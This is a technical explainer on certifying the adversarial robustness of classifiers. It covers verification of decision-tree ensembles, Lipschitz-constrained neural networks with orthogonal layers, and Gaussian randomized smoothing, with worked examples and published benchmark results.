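Each tree can return −1 somewhere in this set, so adding their worst outputs gives −2. This is a valid lower bound, but it doesn't prove robustness. The table lists the outputs the ensemble can actually return.

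| Output of T1 | Output of T2 | Inputs that reach both leaves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | from −1 to −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | above −0.5, up to 0.5 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | above 0.5, up to 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | none | – |

The boxes of the two bad leaves do not overlap, so no input can reach both. The true minimum is therefore 1, and the ensemble is robust on the set. Interval bounds on ReLU networks are also loose because they combine worst cases that no single input can produce.

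Checking every combination of leaves is exact but quickly becomes impossible, since an ensemble of 200 trees with 256 leaves each has about 10⁴⁸¹ combinations. Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a counterexample in a given box is NP-complete, a result that Chen and colleagues attribute to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015). Their paper, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, also gives a MILP that finds the nearest input with a different prediction. Its attacks on a digit-recognition task showed that both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to fool. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data and takes a vote, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up the outputs.

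The 3-SAT construction for ReLU networks can be adapted to show that verifying tree ensembles is hard even when the trees have depth three. Each variable is again an input between 0 and 1, and now counts as true if it is above 0.5. For the clause "A or not B or C", we build a tree that tests the three variables in turn, returning 0 as soon as one part of the clause is true and 1 if no part is. The sum of the trees' outputs is the number of failed clauses, so the sum minus 0.5 is negative somewhere in the box exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Because the trees compare each input with 0.5, fractional inputs already count as true or false, and this version needs no extra terms for them.

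### Cliques of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues represent the problem as a graph, with a node for each leaf whose box touches the perturbation set and an edge between two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. For every clique that contains one leaf from each tree, the verifier adds up the leaf values. The two-tree example has three such cliques, with sums of 1, 4 and 1.

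The graph records only which pairs of boxes overlap, while a real input has to lie in all the boxes of a combination at once. For boxes, overlap between every pair guarantees that such an input exists. If every two of several intervals on a line overlap, each one must extend past the rightmost starting point, because it overlaps the interval that starts there. The points just after that start therefore lie in all the intervals. Boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every coordinate, so the same argument applies to each coordinate separately. It also covers the perturbation set, which is a box under the l∞ norm.

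Few shapes other than boxes are guaranteed to share a common point whenever every pair overlaps. Three discs can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point, and so can the regions where the units of a ReLU network are on or off. For example, any two of the conditions x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 can hold together, but no point satisfies all three. A ReLU verifier therefore needs a linear program to check whether a combination of on/off states is possible, whereas a tree verifier only has to compare the ends of intervals.

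Chen and colleagues show that exact verification of K trees with at most n leaves each and d input coordinates takes time proportional to nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. The second figure is polynomial in K and n when d is fixed. For 200 trees of 256 leaves and only two coordinates, it is about 10¹⁰ steps, which is feasible. For an image with 784 pixels, both figures are too large to be practical.

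### Merging a few trees at a time

The algorithm can build the cliques one tree at a time. It compares every leaf of one tree with every leaf of another and replaces each overlapping pair with a single new node. The node's box is the intersection of the two leaves' boxes, and its value is the sum of their values. The merged nodes behave like the leaves of one larger tree, so the algorithm can merge them with a third tree, and so on. Discarding pairs that do not overlap saves work, but the number of nodes can still grow exponentially.

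Chen and colleagues therefore use a multi-level algorithm that can stop before merging all the trees. It first merges them in small groups, of two to four trees in the experiments, and adds up the lowest value in each group. This sum is a valid lower bound because no input can give any group less than its lowest value. If the bound is inconclusive, the algorithm merges the groups into larger ones and computes a new bound. The bound is valid at every level, and merging everything into one group gives the exact minimum.

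To illustrate the levels, we add two trees to the earlier example. T3 returns 1 if x1 ≤ −0.2 and −1 otherwise. T4 returns −1 if x1 ≤ 0.2 and 1 otherwise.

| Groups | Lowest value in each group | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T3 and T4 separately | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 |
| T1 with T2, T3 with T4 | 1, −2 | −1 |
| All four together | 1 | 1 |

Merging in pairs is not enough here because the two pairs have their lowest sums in different places, which only the last merge shows. The sum of T1 and T2 is lowest near the ends of the range, and the sum of T3 and T4 is lowest between −0.2 and 0.2.

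For ensembles with more than two classes, the algorithm compares the predicted class with each of the other classes in turn. It takes the trees that score the predicted class, adds the other class's trees with their outputs negated, and bounds the sum.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP on boosted trees, with inputs scaled between 0 and 1. The table gives averages per input for five of their nine datasets. The multi-level times include a ten-step search for the largest radius the method can certify.

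| Dataset | Trees | Coordinates | Exact radius (MILP) | MILP time | Certified radius (multi-level) | Multi-level time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 10 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Webspam | 100 | 254 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 784 | 0.011 | 6 min | 0.011 | 5 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 200 | 784 | 0.014 | 19 min | 0.012 | 12 s |
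| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 28 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

On HIGGS the multi-level method was about 3,000 times faster than the MILP, but the MILP returned the exact radius, while the multi-level method certified 79 per cent of it, and only 66 per cent on Webspam. For the three slowest datasets in the table, the MILP averages also come from 50 inputs instead of 500.

The linear relaxation of the MILP worked badly for trees. On HIGGS it took 50 minutes per input and certified a radius of 0.00035, an eighth of the true one.

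Training affected the radius more than the choice of verifier did. Training the MNIST ensemble to resist small changes raised its average exact radius from 0.011 to 0.264. For the trained ensemble, the multi-level method certified an average radius of 0.253 in 12.6 seconds, while the MILP took about ten minutes to compute the exact radius.

The method accepts any box as the perturbation set. For example, the box can let a single pixel take every value from 0 to 1 and hold the rest fixed. If verification succeeds, no change to that pixel alone can alter the prediction for that image.

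### Norms other than l∞

The clique method relies on the perturbation set being a box. Under the l2 norm the set is a ball, so pairwise overlap no longer guarantees a common point. Suppose the test point is the origin and the radius is 1. One tree has a bad leaf where x1 > 0.9, and another has one where x2 > 0.9. Each leaf overlaps the disc and the two leaves overlap each other, but the nearest point in both leaves is 1.27 from the origin, outside the disc.

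A stump is a tree with a single test, so it looks at only one coordinate. A sum of stumps can therefore be rearranged into a separate function for each coordinate. Under the l∞ norm, each coordinate can move by the full radius regardless of the others, so the verifier can find the minimum of each function separately and add the results. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute the exact share of test inputs on which a stump ensemble can be fooled.

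Under the l1 or l2 norm, the radius limits the combined change to all coordinates. Suppose the input is the origin, the margin is 7 and there are three stumps. Raising x1 to 0.6 lowers the margin by 5, and raising x2 or x3 to 0.5 lowers it by 4 each. With an l1 radius of 1, an attacker who raises x1 first has only 0.4 left, which is too little to raise either of the others to 0.5. Raising x2 and x3 instead lowers the margin by 8, which changes the class. Choosing the coordinate with the largest effect first, or the largest effect per unit of change, misses this attack because both rules start with x1.

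This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses it to prove that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every lp norm with finite p above zero, including l1 and l2. An lp norm adds up the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root. The paper also adapts a standard knapsack algorithm into a sound but incomplete verifier that runs in polynomial time.

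### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Verifying tree ensembles is NP-complete in general, but a developer can train a kind that is easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* defines one such kind, the large-spread ensemble. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most k, then any two thresholds on the same coordinate in different trees of the ensemble must be more than 2k apart.

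The paper illustrates the reason with three trees that vote, whose thresholds on one coordinate are 10, 12 and 17. The attacker can change the coordinate by up to 2. At an input of 11, lowering the value fools the tree with threshold 10 and raising it fools the tree with threshold 12, but no change does both. The vote is therefore robust even though two of the three trees are not, which a verifier that examined the trees one by one would miss. The attacker cannot reach both 12 and 17 from any single input, because they are 5 apart and the attacker's range is 4 wide.

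In a large-spread ensemble, changing one coordinate can therefore cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees use different coordinates, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. To verify a vote among m trees, the algorithm finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size and combines just enough of the smallest to win a majority. Suppose there are five trees, and the three smallest attacks change separate coordinates by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The combined change has an l2 norm of 0.71 and an l∞ norm of 0.5, so with k = 0.6 the vote is robust under l2 but not under l∞. The running time is proportional to N + m log m whichever norm is used, where N is the total number of nodes.

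Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the paper's random forests, any two trees had thresholds too close together because the trees kept using the same important coordinates. The paper's program trains a forest with several times as many trees as needed. It then adds trees to the ensemble one at a time, choosing the tree that conflicts with the others on the fewest coordinates and moving the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If the conflicts persist after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For large ensembles, it can also divide the coordinates into groups and train a separate set of trees on each.

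The following results are for 101 trees of depth 6 and the largest l∞ change tested on each dataset. All four tasks have two classes. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly both with and without an attack. The ± figures reflect inputs that SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary tree ensembles, could not settle within one second.

| Dataset | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
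|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

In the MNIST accuracy range, 0.97 is for 25 trees of depth 4, and 0.99 is for the 101 trees described here, the same accuracy as the ordinary forest. The restriction's trade-off between accuracy and robustness varies a great deal between tasks. On the two image tasks, accuracy fell by at most four points and robustness rose a lot. On Webspam, accuracy fell by nine points and robustness rose by one. The malware detector lost nine points of accuracy even at the smallest change tested, 0.005, where its robustness rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

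The restriction reliably lets a verifier reach a definite answer. On the MNIST task, the paper's verifier, CARVE, decided every test input for the restricted forest, taking under a second for each and 129 seconds in total. For the ordinary forest, SILVA left 190 inputs undecided with a limit of one minute per input, and 166 with a limit of ten minutes.

### Large-spread boosted trees

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from votes, where every tree counts the same, to boosted trees, whose outputs are numbers. Under the l∞ norm, the algorithm finds the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the values, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The same calculation gave −2 instead of 1 for T1 and T2, but it is exact in a large-spread ensemble, because the worst leaves of different trees always overlap. T1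 and T2 have thresholds 1 apart, so they count as large-spread only for k below 0.5, and the example used k = 1.

For l1, l2 and other finite p, the problem remains NP-hard. In a vote, the attacker picks the trees that need the least perturbation to fool, but in a boosted ensemble, fooling those trees may have little effect on the sum. The three-stump example shows that the large-spread restriction cannot help. No two of its stumps share a coordinate, so it is already large-spread, and the attacker still faces a knapsack problem.

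Calzavara and colleagues solve that problem with a table that has a row for each tree and a column for each unit of the attacker's budget. Each entry holds the most damage the attacker can do to the trees up to that row with that much budget. The budget has to be a whole number, so the program multiplies distances by a power of ten, and every extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider. To keep the table small, the program can round down the distance each attack needs and round up the budget. It may then reject some robust inputs, but it never certifies a non-robust one.

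The authors trained these ensembles by modifying LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to earlier ones. Under the l∞ norm, accuracy matched that of ordinary boosted trees to two decimal places on all three datasets. Under the l1 norm and the l0 norm, which counts how many coordinates change, accuracy was at most 0.03 lower. They suggest that the restriction hurts boosting less because each tree is trained to compensate for the weaknesses of the previous ones.

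Robustness did not always improve. On Fashion-MNIST with an l1 change of 0.15, it was 0.66, compared with 0.72 for ordinary boosted trees. The speed advantage also depended on the data. For 500 Fashion-MNIST inputs and an l∞ change of 0.015, the new verifier took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST with a change of 0.01, SILVA took 1 second and the new verifier took 13. The authors have no clear explanation for this, beyond noting that some instances of NP-hard problems are easy.

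The table below brings together the cost of exact verification for each kind of model.

| Model | l∞ norm | l1, l2 and other finite p ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear | Linear |
| Sum of stumps | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| General tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Large-spread vote | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Large-spread boosted trees | Linear | NP-hard |

The developer of a large-spread ensemble must choose k before training. The fast algorithms remain exact for changes smaller than k, but for larger changes the thresholds may be too close together, so attacks are no longer guaranteed to combine.

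### Searching beyond one test point

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for glitches anywhere in the input space. A glitch is a place where the output jumps one way and then back again as a single coordinate increases slightly. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch is different from a failure of local robustness. Inputs near an ordinary class boundary are non-robust, but the boundary is not a fault, since the class has to change somewhere.

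Chen and colleagues' verifier found 258 robustness violations when it was used to check the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points of a published boosted-tree classifier. In 35 cases, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a boundary there was to be expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby training data had the same class, and in the other 86 there was no nearby pair of training points to compare. The researchers who ran this check also trained a breast-cancer model and found a glitch in a measurement of cell shape, which three oncologists independently confirmed was an anomaly.

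Detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The paper's tool, Vikriti, searches for them with MILP or SMT solvers. In most cases it finished within about an hour and a half on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 with hundreds of coordinates. These ensembles are much larger than those Chen and colleagues tested, except for one with 1,000 shallower trees. Vikriti's time is for one search of the whole input space, so it cannot be compared directly with a time per test point.

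In their 2026 survey of the field, Vidal and Ferry still describe exact robustness analysis of tree ensembles as a task for MILP and SMT solvers. They note that simple structure, such as shallow trees or a small ensemble, can make exact certification practical at larger scales.

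## How Lipschitz networks are verified from one constant

A verifier for a Lipschitz network only has to check whether the scores at the test input are far enough apart, given the known limit on how fast they can change. Unlike the verifiers for ReLU networks and tree ensembles, it has no cases to search. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the check takes one forward pass, the same computation that the network performs to classify the input.

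### From the margin to a radius

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of class scores, with the l2 norm for both inputs and scores. A perturbation δ then changes the score vector by some v whose length is at most L‖δ‖. Suppose class A has the highest score and leads the runner-up, B, by a margin M. To change the class, v has to close that gap. The shortest v that does so lowers A's score by M/2, raises B's by M/2 and leaves the other scores alone. Its length is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2, so no perturbation shorter than

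M / (√2 · L)

can change the class.

For example, if L = 1 and the scores are 3.1, 1.7 and 0.4, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4/√2 = 0.99. A more cautious calculation would let A fall by 1 and B rise by 1 per unit of distance, so that they meet after 0.7. That cannot happen under the l2 norm, because a perturbation of length 1 moves the whole score vector by at most 1, and moving two scores by 1 each would take a vector of length √2. (The one-dimensional example earlier had no √2 because its constant described the margin itself.)

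*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the radius for every lp norm. It is M/L for l1 and M/(2L) for l∞, where two scores can both change by the full amount L allows.

The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the scores may change more slowly near an input than L allows. A large margin does not certify robustness without a bound on L. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. On one photograph, an ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, yet its certified radius is about 0.24.

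### Keeping the constant at 1

If one function's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input and the next function's by at most 3, applying them in turn changes the output by at most 6 per unit of input. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU has constant 1. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's constant is also at most 1 at any depth.

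In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually too large to be useful, although *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception. Designers of Lipschitz networks control each layer's constant.

Limiting only the spectral norm of each layer can leave the bound on L much too high. Suppose one layer keeps x1 and shrinks x2 to a tenth, and the next shrinks x1 to a tenth and keeps x2. Each has a spectral norm of 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length. The bound on L is still 1, so the certified radii are ten times smaller than they need to be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because their product also preserves the length of every vector, so the bound of 1 stays exact for the linear layers.

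An early method, Parseval networks, penalized non-orthogonal weight matrices in the training loss. Brau and colleagues explain that this only brings the matrices close to orthogonality, so it does not guarantee the Lipschitz constant. Most later designs compute each matrix from other parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix.

### A layer that is orthogonal by construction

One such design is the block reflector layer of *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). It computes W from a matrix θ that training can change freely:

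W = I − 2P, where P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The columns of θ must be linearly independent, so that the inverse exists. P projects a vector onto the space that those columns span. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P, and P is also symmetric. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². A layer that multiplies by W therefore preserves lengths, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

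If θ is the single column (1, 2), for example, then θᵀθ = 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W is a reflection, since it sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ because every step produces another reflection. After training, the developer can compute W once and store it.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the layer applies the formula above to each matrix. This adds a Fourier transform and an inverse transform to every layer, in training and in use.

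Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid convolutions altogether. Their network mixes the channels (the values stored at each pixel) with orthogonal matrices, and passes information between pixels by shifting some channels one pixel sideways, up or down. They chose shifts because a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. To see why, consider two images that each contain one bright pixel, in different places. They are perpendicular as vectors, and a linear map that preserves lengths keeps them perpendicular. Their outputs are two shifted copies of the filter. If the filter had several non-zero entries, some shift would make the copies overlap in just one pair of them, and the outputs would not be perpendicular. (This assumes an image about twice as wide as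 the filter, so that the copies do not also overlap by wrapping around the edge.)

LipNeXt also trains its orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a matrix with Aᵀ = −A. W stays orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀexp(A) = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. To save time, LipNeXt uses only the first few terms of the series for exp(A) when A is small, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

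Standard transformers do not fit this scheme. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, and the slope of a product such as x · x grows without limit as x grows, so no constant bounds it. Versions of attention with bounded slopes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent

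Limiting the weights also limits which functions a network can compute. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network must be linear if it has a single output, matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1, a monotonic activation such as ReLU, and a slope of magnitude 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU that is off has slope 0, so it blocks the input's influence through that unit. The network can keep a slope of magnitude 1 only if every unit that matters stays on, which leaves it with no nonlinearity. ReLU networks with this weight limit therefore cannot represent even some very simple functions, such as |x|.

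We can calculate the shortfall for a network with one hidden layer, which is a sum of terms aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ). The squares of the aᵢ sum to at most 1, as do the squares of the wᵢ. Each term changes the slope of the sum once, by aᵢ|wᵢ|, and these changes total at most 1. The slope of |x| goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so the steepest symmetric V this network can make is |x|/2.

A network that cannot reach the slope its Lipschitz bound allows can have a smaller certified radius, even with the same decision boundaries. Suppose the input 0 belongs to class A, the boundaries are at −1 and 1, and the margin function is 1 − |x|. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its value at 0 is 1, so the certified radius is 1, which is the true robust distance. A network limited to half the slope can put the boundaries in the same places with (1 − |x|)/2, but its margin at 0 is only 0.5, so the certified radius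 falls to 0.5 if the certificate still uses a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Anil and colleagues' remedy is an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the slope. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and a network that uses it can compute |x| exactly. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1.

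The researchers also tested how well networks could learn cone-shaped functions of slope 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49 out of a perfect 1, MaxMin networks scored 0.88, and networks that sorted each whole layer scored 1.00. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with one output and Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. However, the proof assumes limits on the absolute weights into each unit after the first layer, and they left open whether the result holds when spectral norms are limited instead.

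A layer can use ReLU to compute the absolute value with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if it is residual, meaning that it adds its input to its output, because x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Combining the constants of the layer's parts would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, so designers prove the bound of 1 for the layer as a whole. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that networks built from residual layers of this kind can approximate every function with one output and Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

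### The limits are stricter under the l∞ norm

Zhang and colleagues studied networks in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1, which keeps the l∞ Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The activation can be any function with Lipschitz constant 1 that acts on each unit separately. Any two different inputs made of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart under l∞, so some function with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies all such inputs at radius 0.5. But for any non-constant labelling rule that depends only on how many of an input's d coordinates are 1, such as AND, OR or a majority vote, there is a dataset of these inputs on which the networks cannot certify every input at a radius above 1/(2d). For images with 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006.

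The OR function, which is true if at least one input is 1, shows why. Take the all-zero input and the d inputs that contain a single 1. Switching on one coordinate changes the sum in a first-layer unit by the size of that coordinate's weight. These sizes total at most 1, so the average change over the d coordinates is at most 1/d, and the activation cannot enlarge it. The weights in later layers obey the same limit, so the average change in each unit, and in each of the two class scores, is also at most 1/d. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at most 2/d on average, but it must change sign every time for the network to compute OR correctly. For at least one coordinate, the input before or after the switch therefore has a margin of at most 1/d, which gives a radius of at most 1/(2d).

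A unit that outputs its largest input avoids this limit, because its output goes from 0 to 1 whichever coordinate is switched on, and its l∞ constant is still 1. MaxMin compares only two values, so Zhang and colleagues show that MaxMin networks need a depth proportional to d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs, while networks whose units compute an l∞ distance need two layers. Their design, SortNet, takes weighted sums of sorted values and includes both kinds of network as special cases. In 2022 it certified 93.4 per cent of the MNIST test images at an l∞ radius of 0.3, where a GroupSort network achieved only a trivial result. On CIFAR-10 it certified 56.9 per cent at 2/255 and 40.4 per cent at 8/255.

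These results limit what the network can compute, so a better verifier cannot overcome them. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the larger of x1 and x2 as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), but the restriction forbids this because the absolute values of the weights inside the ReLU add up to 2.

### Training does most of the work

A verifier that uses only the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L can do little to improve the radius of a trained Lipschitz network. Larger radii have to come from training that increases M relative to L. Scaling up the scores does not help, because it multiplies M and L by the same factor. Ordinary training can reduce its loss this way, so it produces large margins and large constants together.

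*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, a training method that builds the certificate into the loss. It adds a "not certified" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε for the desired radius ε. In the earlier example, with scores of 3.1 and 1.7 and L = 1, the extra class scores 2.41 for ε = 0.5. This is below the top score of 3.1, so the input is certified at that radius. For ε = 1 the extra class scores 3.11, so the input is not certified. Training with a standard loss then pushes the correct class's score above the extra class's, by raising the margin or lowering L.

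The GloRo networks had bounds on L several orders of magnitude smaller than those of standard networks. The bounds were also much tighter. The steepest local slope the researchers could find was between 6 and 35 per cent of the bound, compared with practically 0 per cent in the standard networks.

A single global Lipschitz constant is enough in principle if inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. For two classes, A and B, a suitable function is half the distance to the nearest B input minus half the distance to the nearest A input. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, is at least ε on every A input and is at most −ε on every B input, so it certifies them all at radius ε. However, it relies on memorised inputs, and a useful classifier must also classify new inputs correctly.

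In practice, training for larger radii reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of their largest LipNeXt on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The version trained for a radius of 36/255 classified 57.0 per cent of the test images correctly, and the version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0 per cent correctly. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have exceeded 80 per cent for years.

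### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, appears to hold most of the records for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tables also include BRONet, a 2025 network built from block reflector layers, and two older designs, AOL and LiResNet. All figures come from Hu and colleagues, who took some of them from earlier papers. The radii are l2 distances. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 out of 255 steps in one colour value, or about two thirds of a step in each of the 3,072 values.

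| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
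| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate on clean images than the smaller one but certified fewer images at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images generated by a diffusion model raised certified accuracy at every radius. At 108/255, BRONet gained 12 points from the added images, while LipNeXt was only 1.3 points ahead of BRONet when both used the same kind of data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the dataset again.

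| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, BRONet with generated images came within half a point of a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size. The gain from scale was clearer at radius 1, where doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points, but the best network still certified fewer than a quarter of the test images.

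### When the computed constant is too small

The certificate divides by L, so a program that underestimates L reports radii that are too large. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and approaches the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, starting from equal parts of both, the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.84 and 1.96, while the true norm is 2. Stopping at the first estimate would inflate the radius by 26 per cent. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop early.

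Such errors have occurred in published software. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a certifier, formally proved it correct, and found exploitable faults in GloRo's reference implementation while doing so. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded far too often for the figure to be true.

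Even when L is correct, rounding can invalidate a certificate. A tiny change of input can make a rounded score jump to the next value the machine can represent, so the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that did its own calculations in exact arithmetic. An adversary who controlled the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's repair keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a bound, valid over the whole perturbation set, on how far rounding can move the scores.

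## How smoothed classifiers are certified by sampling

The verifier for a smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on noisy copies of the input, estimates how often the most common class comes up, and converts that probability into a certified radius. It doesn't need the base classifier's thresholds, weights or Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be certified from this probability when the noise is Gaussian.

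Let f be the base classifier and g the smoothed one, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above one half, then g returns A for every input within l2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The number Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a normal variable stays below with probability p.

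### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies of the two inputs form two overlapping clouds. We know f returns A on a share p of the first cloud, and we want the smallest share of the second on which it could return A. If that share is above one half, g still returns A at x + δ.

At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

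exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. In the worst case, A is as rare as possible in the second cloud, so it occupies the points where the ratio is lowest, which are all the points up to a certain distance along δ. These points form a half-space, one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same p would leave out part of the half-space and include an equal share of the first cloud from beyond the boundary. The ratio is higher there, so A's share of the second cloud would rise. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

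The boundary of the half-space lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards it, which leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

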